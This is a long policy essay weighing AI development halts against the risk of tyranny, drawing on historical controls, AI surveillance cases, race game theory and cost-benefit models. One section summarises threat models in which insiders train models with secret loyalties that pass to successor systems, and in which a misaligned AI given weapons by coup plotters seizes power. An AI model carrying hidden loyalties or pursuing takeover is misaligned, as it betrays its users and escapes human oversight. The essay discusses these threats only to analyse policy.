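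The courts helped bring this about, but they never settled the principle. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its ruling in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government issued the new rules before that happened. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), Bernstein's press release, reports that a judge eventually dismissed the lawsuit after a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of the revised rules. Bernstein's freedom to publish therefore depended on the government's promise not to interfere with researchers.

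The encryption controls are good evidence that one country can't keep useful software to itself for long. They are weaker evidence against a worldwide limit on chips, because strong encryption runs on any computer and most other countries had little interest in helping the United States. They also show that restrictions can narrow over time. Robin Hanson warns that regulators tend to widen their scope, but that didn't happen here, where a profitable industry, campaigners and a stubborn academic all pushed for looser controls.

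### Gene splicing and cloning

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that moved genes between organisms, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards matched to the risk, and to put off the most dangerous experiments.

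The US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke them. A few researchers broke them anyway. In 1977 a San Francisco team trying to clone the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that officials hadn't yet approved. Three years later Martin Cline, a Californian doctor, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without permission and lost research grants as a result. The institutes relaxed the guidelines within a few years, as experience suggested that most of the experiments were safe.

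Biologists therefore lost little freedom, and only briefly. Supporters of an AI pause want it to end the same way, but the biologists had an easier task. They worked in a small number of laboratories, mostly on public money, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. When the open letter of March 2023 asked AI companies for a similar pause, none of them stopped. Asilomar also didn't restrain governments. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their own government was secretly preparing to use genetic engineering in biological weapons.

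Human reproductive cloning has been off limits for longer. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and dozens of countries soon outlawed cloning people. The United States never passed a federal ban and relies on state laws, funding rules and its drug regulator. A company called Clonaid said in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby, but it never offered proof, and nobody has credibly shown one since. Cloning a person is probably feasible, because Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018.

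Governments have enforced the ban on human cloning without spying on fertility patients. However, the ban is easy to enforce because hardly anyone wants to break it. Cloned animals often die before or soon after birth, and a country that cloned people would gain no military or economic advantage. Someone may still try, as a related case of gene editing shows. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, and a court sent him to prison for three years. He had kept the work quiet until the announcement, so the authorities could punish him but couldn't undo the edits.

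### Americans' telephone records

Unlike these controls, the fight against terrorism led to mass surveillance. Soon after the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

The fullest official account of the NSA's telephone records programme is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency. For more than four years the NSA ran the programme on the president's orders alone. In 2006 a secret court approved it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The government argued in effect that everyone's calls were relevant, and only its own lawyers appeared before the court.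 The court didn't publish an opinion explaining its reasoning until August 2013, after the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had revealed the programme to newspapers.

The rules did limit who could search the database. One of 22 officials first had to find a reasonable suspicion that a telephone number was linked to terrorism. Analysts could then look up the number's contacts, those people's contacts, and the contacts of that second group. If each person had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single suspicious number would give analysts access to the records of about a million people.

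PCLOB found no threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who wasn't planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. PCLOB also concluded that Section 215 gave the programme no adequate legal basis. Two later members of the board point out in *Statement of Board Members Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze* that the board split three to two on its main findings about the programme's value.

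PCLOB found no significant intentional misuse of the telephone records. It still considered the harm serious, because people who know the government keeps a list of their calls may avoid contacting a journalist or a campaign group. The NSA's record with other surveillance systems also gave reason to doubt that restraint would last. In 2013 its inspector general told Congress that staff had deliberately misused those systems 12 times in the previous decade, in several cases to spy on lovers or spouses.

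Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015, fourteen years after it began. Under a replacement program, telephone companies kept the records and the NSA requested only those connected to a suspect. The replacement cost more than $100 million over three years, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, and had repeated errors. The NSA shut it down, and its legal authority lapsed in 2020.

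Officials stretched the vague word "relevant" in Section 215 to cover nearly the whole population, and they could just as easily stretch an AI halt that banned anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The sunset clause did little to help, since Congress extended Section 215 twice while most of the public had no idea what it permitted. But voters could still change their government throughout. Mass surveillance went on for years without leading to lasting tyranny, and Congress ended it once people knew about it.

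### How far AI resembles these cases

Scher and colleagues, who support a halt, also cite American surveillance, export controls, nuclear inspections and limits on nuclear publications as precedents for the powers their treaty needs. These precedents show that a democracy can have such powers and remain a democracy, but the cases of the plutonium patients and the telephone records show that the powers can still do harm.

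AI has something in common with each of the earlier technologies:

| Technology | Who wanted it | What officials could inspect | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Some governments | Uranium, plutonium and large plants | Slowly, through spies and stolen designs |
| Chemical weapons | A few governments and terrorists | Factories and stocks of chemicals | Recipes easily, large-scale production less so |
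| Strong encryption | Banks, companies and ordinary internet users | Very little | Immediately, as a file |
| Human cloning | Very few people | Clinics and laboratories | Not at all, as far as anyone knows |
| Frontier AI | Companies, armies and ordinary computer users | Chips and data centres | Slowly if it takes a new training run, immediately if someone releases the weights |

Training a frontier model is like building a nuclear weapon in that it requires rare equipment that inspectors can count. This equipment is in one respect easier to control than uranium, because every leading chip factory depends on a single company, ASML, while more than a dozen countries mine uranium. Once someone publishes the finished model, it is more like the encryption program PGP, because anyone can copy it.

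Demand for AI is a much bigger problem. Only governments wanted nuclear bombs, but companies expect large profits from AI, and many people already rely on it at work. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could offer its members peaceful reactors in return for giving up the bomb. An AI treaty can offer continued use of today's models, which is a reasonable deal for most users but a poor one for a company that has borrowed billions to build the next model.

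*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a 2023 essay answering Nora Belrose's and Matthew Barnett's warnings about a long AI pause, takes a more optimistic view of the precedents. After 1978, the United States did not start and finish another new nuclear power plant until 2023, because regulators made new plants so expensive that companies stopped ordering them. Nuclear power supplies about 20% of American electricity, although officials in 1973 had forecast 56% by 2000. Someone in 1978 who knew this was coming might have expected a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian state, but none of these happened.

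The essay lists other technologies that people have held back without a police state, including geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and trials that infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It argues that innovation depends on a few places with the right mix of skills, money and law, so a field that regulators suppress in one country often doesn't move to another. Because copying is easier than inventing, governments have a better chance of preventing a new technology than of containing an existing one.

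The essay's examples usefully correct the assumption that only a police state could stop a valuable technology, but they have less in common with a worldwide AI halt than the essay suggests. Electricity companies that gave up on reactors could burn coal or gas instead, so nobody had much reason to build a reactor in secret. There may be no such substitute for an AI that can do research. The essay also expresses doubt that politicians would believe the promises of AI companies, which has become less convincing as spending on AI has soared.

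A reader of the essay objected that its examples leave out failed controls, such as those on alcohol, drugs and online piracy, and suggested that people can break these bans undetected and with few resources. Enforcement also did the most damage to liberty in these cases. American prisons and jails hold hundreds of thousands of people for drug offences. In 1928 the Supreme Court let federal agents tap a bootlegger's telephones without a warrant, and that ruling stood until 1967, long after Prohibition ended.

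The effect of a ban on liberty seems to depend more on how many people could break it than on how dangerous the banned thing is. Hydrogen bombs are far more dangerous than whisky, but inspectors can control them by watching a few hundred sites. A halt to AI development would resemble nuclear control as long as training requires a data centre, but would become more like Prohibition if a gaming computer were enough.

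The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence covers about 50 years, which makes it more relevant to a halt of several decades than to a permanent one. It argues that a police state would probably be no better than ordinary regulation at sustaining a ban for a thousand years, since either would collapse once a new generation stopped believing in it. The Soviet Union may have collapsed this way. Another reader replied that cheap surveillance drones could prevent such a collapse by removing the threat of an uprising. None of the historical cases tests that possibility, because every government in them still depended on people for surveillance.

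## Whether unrestricted development would keep people free

Without a halt to AI development, the companies and governments with the strongest AI will change the world, and they may not leave everyone else free. Critics of a halt usually compare it with the freedom people have now, but that freedom may not last even if there is no halt.

Solving alignment wouldn't be enough to keep people free. An aligned superintelligence would still serve somebody, who could use it to rule without needing soldiers, workers or taxpayers.

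### Seizing power with AI

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force. Legislators got into the building and voted the decree down within about three hours, and Yoon later lost office. If Yoon had sent drones running obedient software instead of soldiers, the attempt might have worked.

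Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described three forms of this danger in 2025. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to serve them secretly while it appeared to serve its customers. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass on the hidden loyalty, perhaps to systems that an army later bought. A few people could also have sole use of a model far better than any other at hacking, strategy and weapons design, before outsiders knew it existed.

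Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and share access to the strongest systems among several institutions. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds that courts and legislatures should oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps by giving judges control of an off switch, and that governments should never use fully autonomous weapons on their own citizens. These rules are much milder than a halt, but they are still restrictions. Unrestricted development would leave each company and general to decide whether to follow them.

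A coup of this kind could also turn into an AI takeover. The plotters would have to trust their AI with weapons and government offices, and they couldn't employ many people to supervise it without risking exposure. If the AI was misaligned, they would have given it the access it needed to seize power itself.

Scher and colleagues expect that on the present course a private company, possibly working with government agencies, will probably build superintelligence, and that "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control it. They don't explain how they reached this number. It may be too low, because boards, staff and regulators normally constrain executives. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, for example, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the company couldn't build anything without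 its researchers. Once AI does most of the research, employees will have much less power over whoever runs the company.

Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He cites the East India Company, a business that came to act like a state, as a warning. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he listed AI companies among the dangers in an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, and admitted that this was awkward for the head of one. He suggests that AI companies should divide power internally more than other businesses do, and offers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as a model. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all.

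### Whether open models and competition would spread power

Competition is the usual answer to these fears. If five companies have similar AI, none can easily overpower the others. If anyone can download a strong model, citizens can use it to protect their computers, investigate officials or fight a court case. Amodei would give anyone facing government action a legal right to use AI at least as capable as the government's.

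The best open-weight models are only about four months behind, so this answer has some support. But how much work a model can do depends on how many chips run it. A newspaper with eight chips and a company with a million could run the same open model, and the company could do 125,000 times as much work with it. A four-month lag also matters more as progress speeds up, because at twice the earlier pace, the leader gains as much in four months as it used to gain in eight. And the lag is measured against released models, while the people best placed to seize power would be using unreleased ones.

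Companies can also stop releasing open models whenever they like. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, observes that Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and has an interest in describing them this way, but they have a plausible commercial reason to do it, since a company has trouble charging for a model it gives away. Open models also help governments. The same paper reports that the Chinese military has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

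Giving everyone a superintelligence at once would be reckless, because some people would use it to kill. In 2026, one supporter of a pause outlined a gradual version, in which AI would improve slowly and many people would get access to each new system. A developer who kept the latest system back would then lose a fight against the rest of the world, which would have AI almost as good. The plan's author gives it perhaps a 1% to 10% chance of working. It would also require a binding international agreement, monitoring of chips, and a way to shut down the data centres of anyone who cheated, which is much of the enforcement that critics of a halt want to avoid.

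Competition is therefore a check on power while several developers have similar capabilities and their systems are far from giving any of them a decisive advantage. It is much less reliable if AI research accelerates enough for one developer to get far ahead, and it does little to restrain a government that can give orders to every company in the country.

### How governments already use AI against citizens

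The best statistical evidence on AI and repression comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2022) combined records of local unrest over about a decade with data on AI firms and government contracts. After unrest in an area, the local government bought more facial recognition technology.

It is harder to tell whether these purchases worked, because places that buy a lot of surveillance equipment may differ from others in many ways. The researchers used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but is unrelated to police budgets. Where governments had bought more facial recognition, weather that normally brings out protesters led to less unrest. ScienceBlog notes that the researchers could not estimate the effect on unrest directly, so this is good evidence that the technology deters protest but not a precise measure of how much.

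The study also found that government contracts made the AI firms more innovative. MIT News describes a cycle in which the technology suppresses dissent and government spending on it strengthens the industry. This weakens the hope that dictatorships will fall behind in AI because they stifle new thinking.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems that governments and their partners use in different countries. It follows each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state, using official documents, audits, leaked screenshots and investigative journalism.

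| System | Where it operates | What investigators found | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Police combine medical, location and phone data, and single out Uyghurs for detention | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow metro | Police use a system for paying fares by face to find protesters | Expanding |
| Lavender | Gaza, by the Israeli military | About 10% of identifications were wrong, and analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target | Reportedly out of use |
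| Flock Safety number-plate readers | Over 6,000 American cities | Police give vague reasons for searches, so audits reveal little | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | 13 British police forces | Officers have wide discretion over when to use them | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam's welfare office | It wrongly flagged more applications from people without Dutch nationality | The city scrapped it after bias audits |

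The Moscow system shows how easily a convenience can become a tool of repression. The city introduced it as a quicker way to pay metro fares. By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. They also arrested some past protesters just before public holidays, before any protest had taken place. Russia's law on biometric data exempts the police and security services.

Sania and colleagues conclude that features which help authoritarian rule also appear in democracies. In the American number-plate network, which isn't a single state system, businesses and residents' associations own much of the data, and informal sharing lets federal agents get around state laws. But the study doesn't show that democracies are as repressive as China or Russia. The researchers chose systems with enough public information in English, looked for features that enable repression, and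 left the safeguards that prevent it for later research. An important difference between the outcomes in the table is that Amsterdam published its test results and officials then shut the system down, whereas nobody in Xinjiang can make the police do that.

None of these systems needed superintelligence. In Xinjiang, sophisticated cameras supply data to fairly simple rules used to choose whom to detain. A ban on superintelligence would therefore leave most of this surveillance in place, and people who want to limit it need privacy laws whether or not they support a halt. Amodei, for example, wants to stop American agencies from buying personal data in bulk from private companies.

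More capable AI would still make repression much cheaper. In 1989 the East German secret police employed about 91,000 people, roughly one for every 180 citizens, and they couldn't read everything they collected. Anthropic thinks powerful AI may make such a staff unnecessary. The studies above don't test that prediction, but they show that governments use AI tools for repression as soon as they have them.

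### The fear of an authoritarian lead

If AI is so useful to dictators, a halt that only democracies obey could be a disaster for freedom. Amodei has made this case more prominently than anyone else. He thinks a country with powerful AI could have the kind of advantage over one three years behind that Marines from the Second World War would have over medieval swordsmen. In his September 2026 essay he writes that not building AI may simply place it in the hands of authoritarian powers, and in his November essay he writes more bluntly that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

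In its policy paper, Anthropic estimates that the United States leads China by at least several months. It thinks the United States could extend this lead to between 12 and 24 months by tightening export controls on chips and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation. The paper cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also argues that a large lead would give American companies time to be careful, while a close race would push both sides to skip safety tests. Only 3 of China's 13 top laboratories had published any safety evaluation as of 2025.

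Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. China's government does run a high-tech surveillance state, and a world it dominated would probably be less free.

Amodei accepts that democracies could also misuse AI. According to The Decoder's summary, his rule is that they may use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He names swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and personalised propaganda among the tools that autocracies could use against their own people. The rule is sensible, but somebody has to enforce it. If a democracy built these tools to deter China, its citizens would have to trust each new government not to use them against the public.

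Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A slightly better model doesn't obviously lead to military domination, because wars also depend on factories, energy, minerals and allies. Bauschard asks why, if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, we should assume that the United States would still control it. This question is difficult for Amodei, who also warns that AI may escape human control. His argument depends on a period in which AI is powerful enough to determine who rules the world but still obeys its owners. This may well happen, but nobody knows how long it would last.

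The Toda Peace Institute objects that risks on the scale Amodei describes extend beyond the borders of a democratic coalition. It wants a United Nations process to design verification that rivals can trust. Amodei also supports some coordination with China, and he applauds the White House for taking steps in September 2026 towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. A hotline is far from a treaty, but it suggests that the two governments don't see every AI issue as a contest.

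### Why a race can be a stag hunt

Whether restraint is naive depends on how the other side would respond. In Carlsmith's stag hunt, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The example doesn't specify how much you care about who is in charge if humanity survives. Suppose you value a world led by your country at 100 points, a world led by your rival at 40, a world that neither dominates at 70, and extinction at 0.

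If you rush and your rival waits, you have a 50% chance of 100 points, for an average of 50. If you wait and your rival rushes, you have a 40% chance of 40 points, for an average of 16. If you both wait, you have a 90% chance of 70 points, for an average of 63. If you both rush and are equally likely to win, your average is 33, halfway between 50 and 16.

| | Your rival waits | Your rival rushes |
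|---|---|---|
| You wait | 63 | 16 |
| You rush | 50 | 33 |

The race is a stag hunt because each country does better to rush if its rival rushes (a payoff of 33 rather than 16) and to wait if its rival waits (63 rather than 50). In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better to rush whatever its rival did, so the two countries would race even though both would prefer a deal.

The result depends on what governments believe and want. Suppose you think a world led by your rival would be as bad as extinction, worth 0 points, and a shared world would be worth 50, halfway between that and your own victory. Waiting together is now worth 45 points, less than the 50 you would get by rushing alone. If your rival feels the same way about you, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Fear of authoritarian AI can therefore make a race harder to stop, even when both governments know it could kill everyone.

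Overconfidence has a similar effect. With the original values, if each government believed that its own project carried a 30% risk instead of 50%, rushing alone would be worth 70 points, more than the 63 from waiting together. A leader who dismissed the risk altogether and expected to win would prefer a race to any treaty, even a perfectly enforceable one.

Secrecy can also prevent cooperation in a stag hunt. With the values in the table, waiting is better only if you think your rival is at least 57% likely to be waiting too. Carlsmith worries that countries might keep racing to improve their algorithms even after agreeing to limit chips, each assuming that the other was doing the same.

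The incentives can also favor waiting more strongly than in a stag hunt. Two hasty projects might be more dangerous than one, because either could lose control of its AI. If racing together raised the risk of extinction to 80%, joining the race would be worth 14 points to you, less than the 16 from letting your rival rush alone. Waiting would then be your best choice whatever your rival did.

The example refutes the claim that rivals must race because each gains by racing whatever the other does. It can't prove that China and the United States would keep a deal, because nobody knows the real numbers. Carlsmith adds that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, since a government that is sure its rival will cheat will rush, giving the rival a reason to rush too. Even governments that don't worry about misalignment might want an agreement, because each would like to stop the other from using AI to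 gain military supremacy.

The AI Futures Project's answer to Amodei fits this reasoning. The project wants an early pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Lifland would resume American development only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, he thinks it should go as slowly as possible without losing to China, while the United States tries to slow China by other means.

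This plan accounts for the authoritarian danger without assuming that China will refuse, but it depends on fast diplomacy. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would let China catch up in about six months. If that is right, negotiators would have even less time to reach a deal before the United States lost its lead, and arms control talks often take years. Amodei's plan avoids this risk by continuing development, but the American lead is far shorter than the slowdown Lifland considers necessary. If Lifland is right, the United States can't both stay ahead of China and take enough time to be safe unless China also slows down.

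## Weighing AI risk against tyranny and delay

Whether the United States races China or waits, it accepts one danger to avoid another. Almost any serious restriction on AI involves the same trade-off. A simple calculation shows which disagreements matter most, although nobody has reliable numbers for it.

### A rule for comparing the dangers

A restriction is worth having if

**a × A > t × T + D + L**

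where:

- **a** is how far the restriction lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, in percentage points
- **A** is how bad that catastrophe would be
- **t** is how far the restriction raises the chance of lasting tyranny, in percentage points
- **T** is how bad lasting tyranny would be
- **D** is the cost of delay, meaning the benefits of advanced AI that people get later or never
- **L** is the cost of the liberties people lose in the meantime, even if no tyranny follows.

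It is convenient to set A at 1. A cost of 1 is then as bad as an extra one-point chance of catastrophe.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A training cap lowers the chance of human extinction from 15% to 10%, but enforcing it raises the chance of lasting tyranny from 3% to 5%. Leaving D and L aside, the benefit is 5 and the harm is 2 × T. The cap is therefore worth having unless tyranny is more than 2.5 times as bad as extinction.

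| Change to the example | Benefit | Cost in tyranny | Left to cover D and L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with tyranny as bad as extinction | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Tyranny is half as bad | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Tyranny is twice as bad | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Rivals ignore the cap, so AI risk falls by only 1 point | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Enforcement needs mass surveillance and adds 8 points of tyranny risk | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| The cap also prevents AI-assisted coups, so tyranny risk falls by 1 point | 5 | −1 | 6 |

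The answer here depends on whether the cap works and how enforcing it changes the chance of tyranny. Doubling or halving the badness of tyranny doesn't change the answer. The last row is easy to overlook. Unrestricted development could also end in tyranny, so t is the chance of tyranny with the cap minus the chance without it, and it may be negative.

The overall level of AI risk matters less than people tend to assume, because the benefit of a restriction depends on how much it reduces that risk. The overall level limits the possible reduction, since no rule can cut a 1% risk by five percentage points. But someone who thinks extinction is 95% likely whatever governments do should expect little benefit from a cap on AI development.

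### What delay costs people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what people who already exist would lose if superintelligence were delayed. About 170,000 of them die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether and when to have a dangerous operation, and rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette.

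His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone immediately, it still raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

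This result is about averages, and hardly anyone would act on it. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The threshold also depends heavily on the 1,400 years, and would drop to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives.

Waiting longer gives researchers more time to make AI safer, but more people die in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50%, Bostrom's assumptions imply a best delay of about nine years when research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and about four years when research halves it each year. If research removes only a hundredth each year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because waiting barely reduces the risk. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

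The best launch date also depends on other assumptions. People who care less about the distant future should prefer a later launch, since centuries of extra life are worth less to them. People who expect life after superintelligence to be much better should prefer an earlier one. Old, sick and poor people generally gain from an earlier launch, so giving priority to the worst off also shortens the best delay.

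One of Bostrom's simplifications overstates the harm of delay. To give people an average of 40 remaining years of life, in his model 2.5% of people die every year from the start. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75% of the world's population a year. The real rate for people now alive would rise as they aged, but far fewer of them would die during a delay of a few years than the model implies.

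Medical progress could also make waiting less harmful. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, because most of them could then expect to live to see it. A halt that exempted medical AI would therefore have a lower D than a halt on all AI.

Bostrom's preferred timing is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they had a system capable of superintelligence, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest during the pause, because researchers could study the real system. The pause would have to be enforced for much less time than a halt lasting decades, which makes it attractive to anyone who fears tyranny.

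But the plan assumes that a finished system is fairly safe until someone deploys it. That is hard to assume of a superintelligence after the Hugging Face break-in, and somebody could also steal its weights. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he is older than most of the people Bostrom's calculations cover, so he has more to gain from an early launch that goes well, but his main worry is that AI will kill him before he is 65.

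### Putting a price on each year

Carlsmith uses simpler figures to estimate the harm from delay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. He also assumes a 0.1% yearly chance, or roughly 10% over a century, of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of delay is worth it if it lowers AI risk enough. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, enough is about 0.1 percentage points; for someone who cares mainly about people now alive, it is about 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks alignment research could easily lower the risk by that much each year for several years, though maybe not for decades. He admits that the other dangers might grow during the delay, for example if AI helped more people make biological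 weapons.

These figures give a rough value for D. Each year of delay subtracts about 0.75 from the standpoint of people now alive and 0.1 from the standpoint of humanity's survival. In the original example, 3 remained after subtracting the harm from tyranny. Four years of delay would use up that remainder on the first view, and thirty years would on the second, leaving nothing to offset lost liberties.

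Delaying AI could mean slower economic growth as well as more deaths. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that AI able to replace human labour might raise economic growth at least tenfold, and that stopping it would then amount to halting technology itself. The essay compares a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880. The comparison is partly fair, but a five-year pause in 1880 would have delayed most of electricity's benefits by only five years, and it would have been well worth it if electricity had had a 10% chance of killing everyone.

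L is harder to estimate. Health economists sometimes ask patients what risk of death they would accept for a cure, and one could ask the same about liberty. An academic who would accept an extra 1-in-1,000 chance of human extinction to publish freely for five years values that freedom at 0.1. Most academics would probably accept only a smaller risk, since their children would share it. L is tiny for a cap that affects a few companies, but it could be large for a research ban that shaped a whole profession for thirty years.

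### When future generations count

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately leaves out people who don't exist yet. In the online discussion of the paper, he said he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered and saw it as only one part of a more plausible view.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* examines the same trade-off for humanity as a whole. It assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes and an AI risk that falls by a tenth each year. Under these assumptions, humanity should wait until AI risk falls to about 1%, when another year of delay would remove about 0.1 percentage points of AI risk but add the same amount of risk from other causes. Starting from 50%, that would take nearly 38 years. Bostrom's assumptions gave nine years for the same starting risk and rate of progress, so most of the difference comes from whose interests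 count.

The essay also finds that self-interested actors should accept more risk than is best for humanity. A head of state aged 75, for example, might reasonably want superintelligence within the decade. This creates a problem for safety research, because a leader who gets a safer system may launch it sooner.

Even on this view, some risk is acceptable. Carlsmith criticises supporters of a halt who would keep it in place for a risk of 1% or less, or until someone formally proves that AI is safe, without asking how much another year would reduce the risk. He still expects that a wise civilisation would delay superintelligence for at least several years.

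### Extinction, AI rule and human tyranny

The example treated every AI catastrophe as extinction, which is too simple. Extinction is permanent and leaves nobody to benefit from anything. AI rule could be nearly as bad, or it could be the benevolent custodian that takes away self-government but keeps people safe and rich. If half of the five-point reduction came from preventing extinction and half from preventing a custodian, someone who considers the custodian a tenth as bad as extinction would count the benefit as 2.75 instead of 5.

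Human tyranny varies just as much in how bad it could be. A human ruler needs air, food and a habitable planet, so humanity would probably survive. But people can be cruel for the sake of cruelty, whereas an AI indifferent to humans would have no reason to torment them. A tyranny that deliberately made billions of people suffer could be worse than extinction.

Human tyranny is probably more likely to end than AI rule. Dictators die, and their heirs quarrel or lose interest in repression. Spain became a democracy within a few years of Franco's death in 1975, although Franco had chosen a successor to preserve the regime. Software doesn't age, and thousands of copies of one AI might never quarrel over who should rule. If the AI were also far more capable than any human, people would have no obvious way to take power back.

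Suppose, again for illustration, that a tyranny its subjects can't remove has a 1% chance each year of ending for some other reason. It would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century, but only about a 1-in-23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. People who live and die under such a tyranny are no better off than under a permanent one, but someone who gives great weight to future generations would consider it far less bad than extinction.

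Superintelligence could remove this hope, because the medicine that gave ordinary people 1,400 years of life would do the same for a dictator. A tyranny that grew out of a worldwide halt would therefore be more likely to end than one that grew out of a race, unless the halt's enforcers built superintelligence for themselves. This means T has a different value on each side of the comparison.

The risk of tyranny still matters. Carlsmith suggests two reasons why people worried about AI safety tend to dismiss permanent authoritarianism: they doubt that it could be nearly as bad as extinction, or that anyone could control a superintelligence well enough to rule with it. He doesn't think either reason justifies ignoring the danger.

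### Whether a pause would last forever

In essays from November 2026, Grace and wolajacy disagree sharply about whether people would restart AI after a pause. Grace argues that anyone who fears they wouldn't must trust today's society so much more than future ones that they would make a huge sacrifice to stop future societies from making the decision. Grace also calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulation, and expects badly designed rules mostly to slow AI down by accident.

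The fear that a pause would drive investors away for good has some recent support. wolajacy cites the crisis over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as a sign of how easily investors are frightened. Without them, only Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, would still drive AI forward. The essay argues that never building superintelligence would be very bad because everyone alive would eventually die without it.

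The argument about investment supports a long delay better than a permanent one. If the price of computing keeps halving every two to three years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost between $10 million and $100 million in twenty years. A university or a rich individual could then restart the work without a stock market boom. People would also find it hard to forget about AI while hundreds of millions of them still used today's models.

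A pause is more likely to become permanent through its own rules. The draft treaty, for example, limits chip research, so Moore's law couldn't be relied on to restart AI development. Either of the treaty's two leading members could also veto a change. Grace's confidence is therefore more justified for a pause that expires than for a treaty with no end date.

The size of this harm depends on values as much as on forecasts. If never building superintelligence is as bad as extinction, a 5% chance of a permanent stop is as bad as a 5% chance of extinction, which cancels the whole benefit in the example. If it is a tenth as bad, the same chance is equivalent to a 0.5% chance of extinction. A person who thinks humanity could flourish for a very long time with today's technology has little reason to be alarmed by a permanent stop.

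Grace's claim about over-regulation holds up well for humanity as a whole, for whom an unnecessary five-year delay is about as bad as half a point of extinction risk. For people now alive, it is as bad as 3.75 points, which isn't minuscule. A bad rule can also give officials powers that they abuse. That harm belongs under t and L, and restarting AI research later wouldn't undo it.

### Rights that may not be traded

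A calculation like this can justify almost anything if the stakes are high enough. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves eight lives on average, so by this reasoning it would be right to kill an innocent researcher to do it. Most people think that would be wrong, however careful the arithmetic.

Robert Nozick called rights "side constraints", which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal and are not weighed against it. He left open whether a government might violate them to prevent a catastrophe, which is the question that matters for restrictions on AI development.

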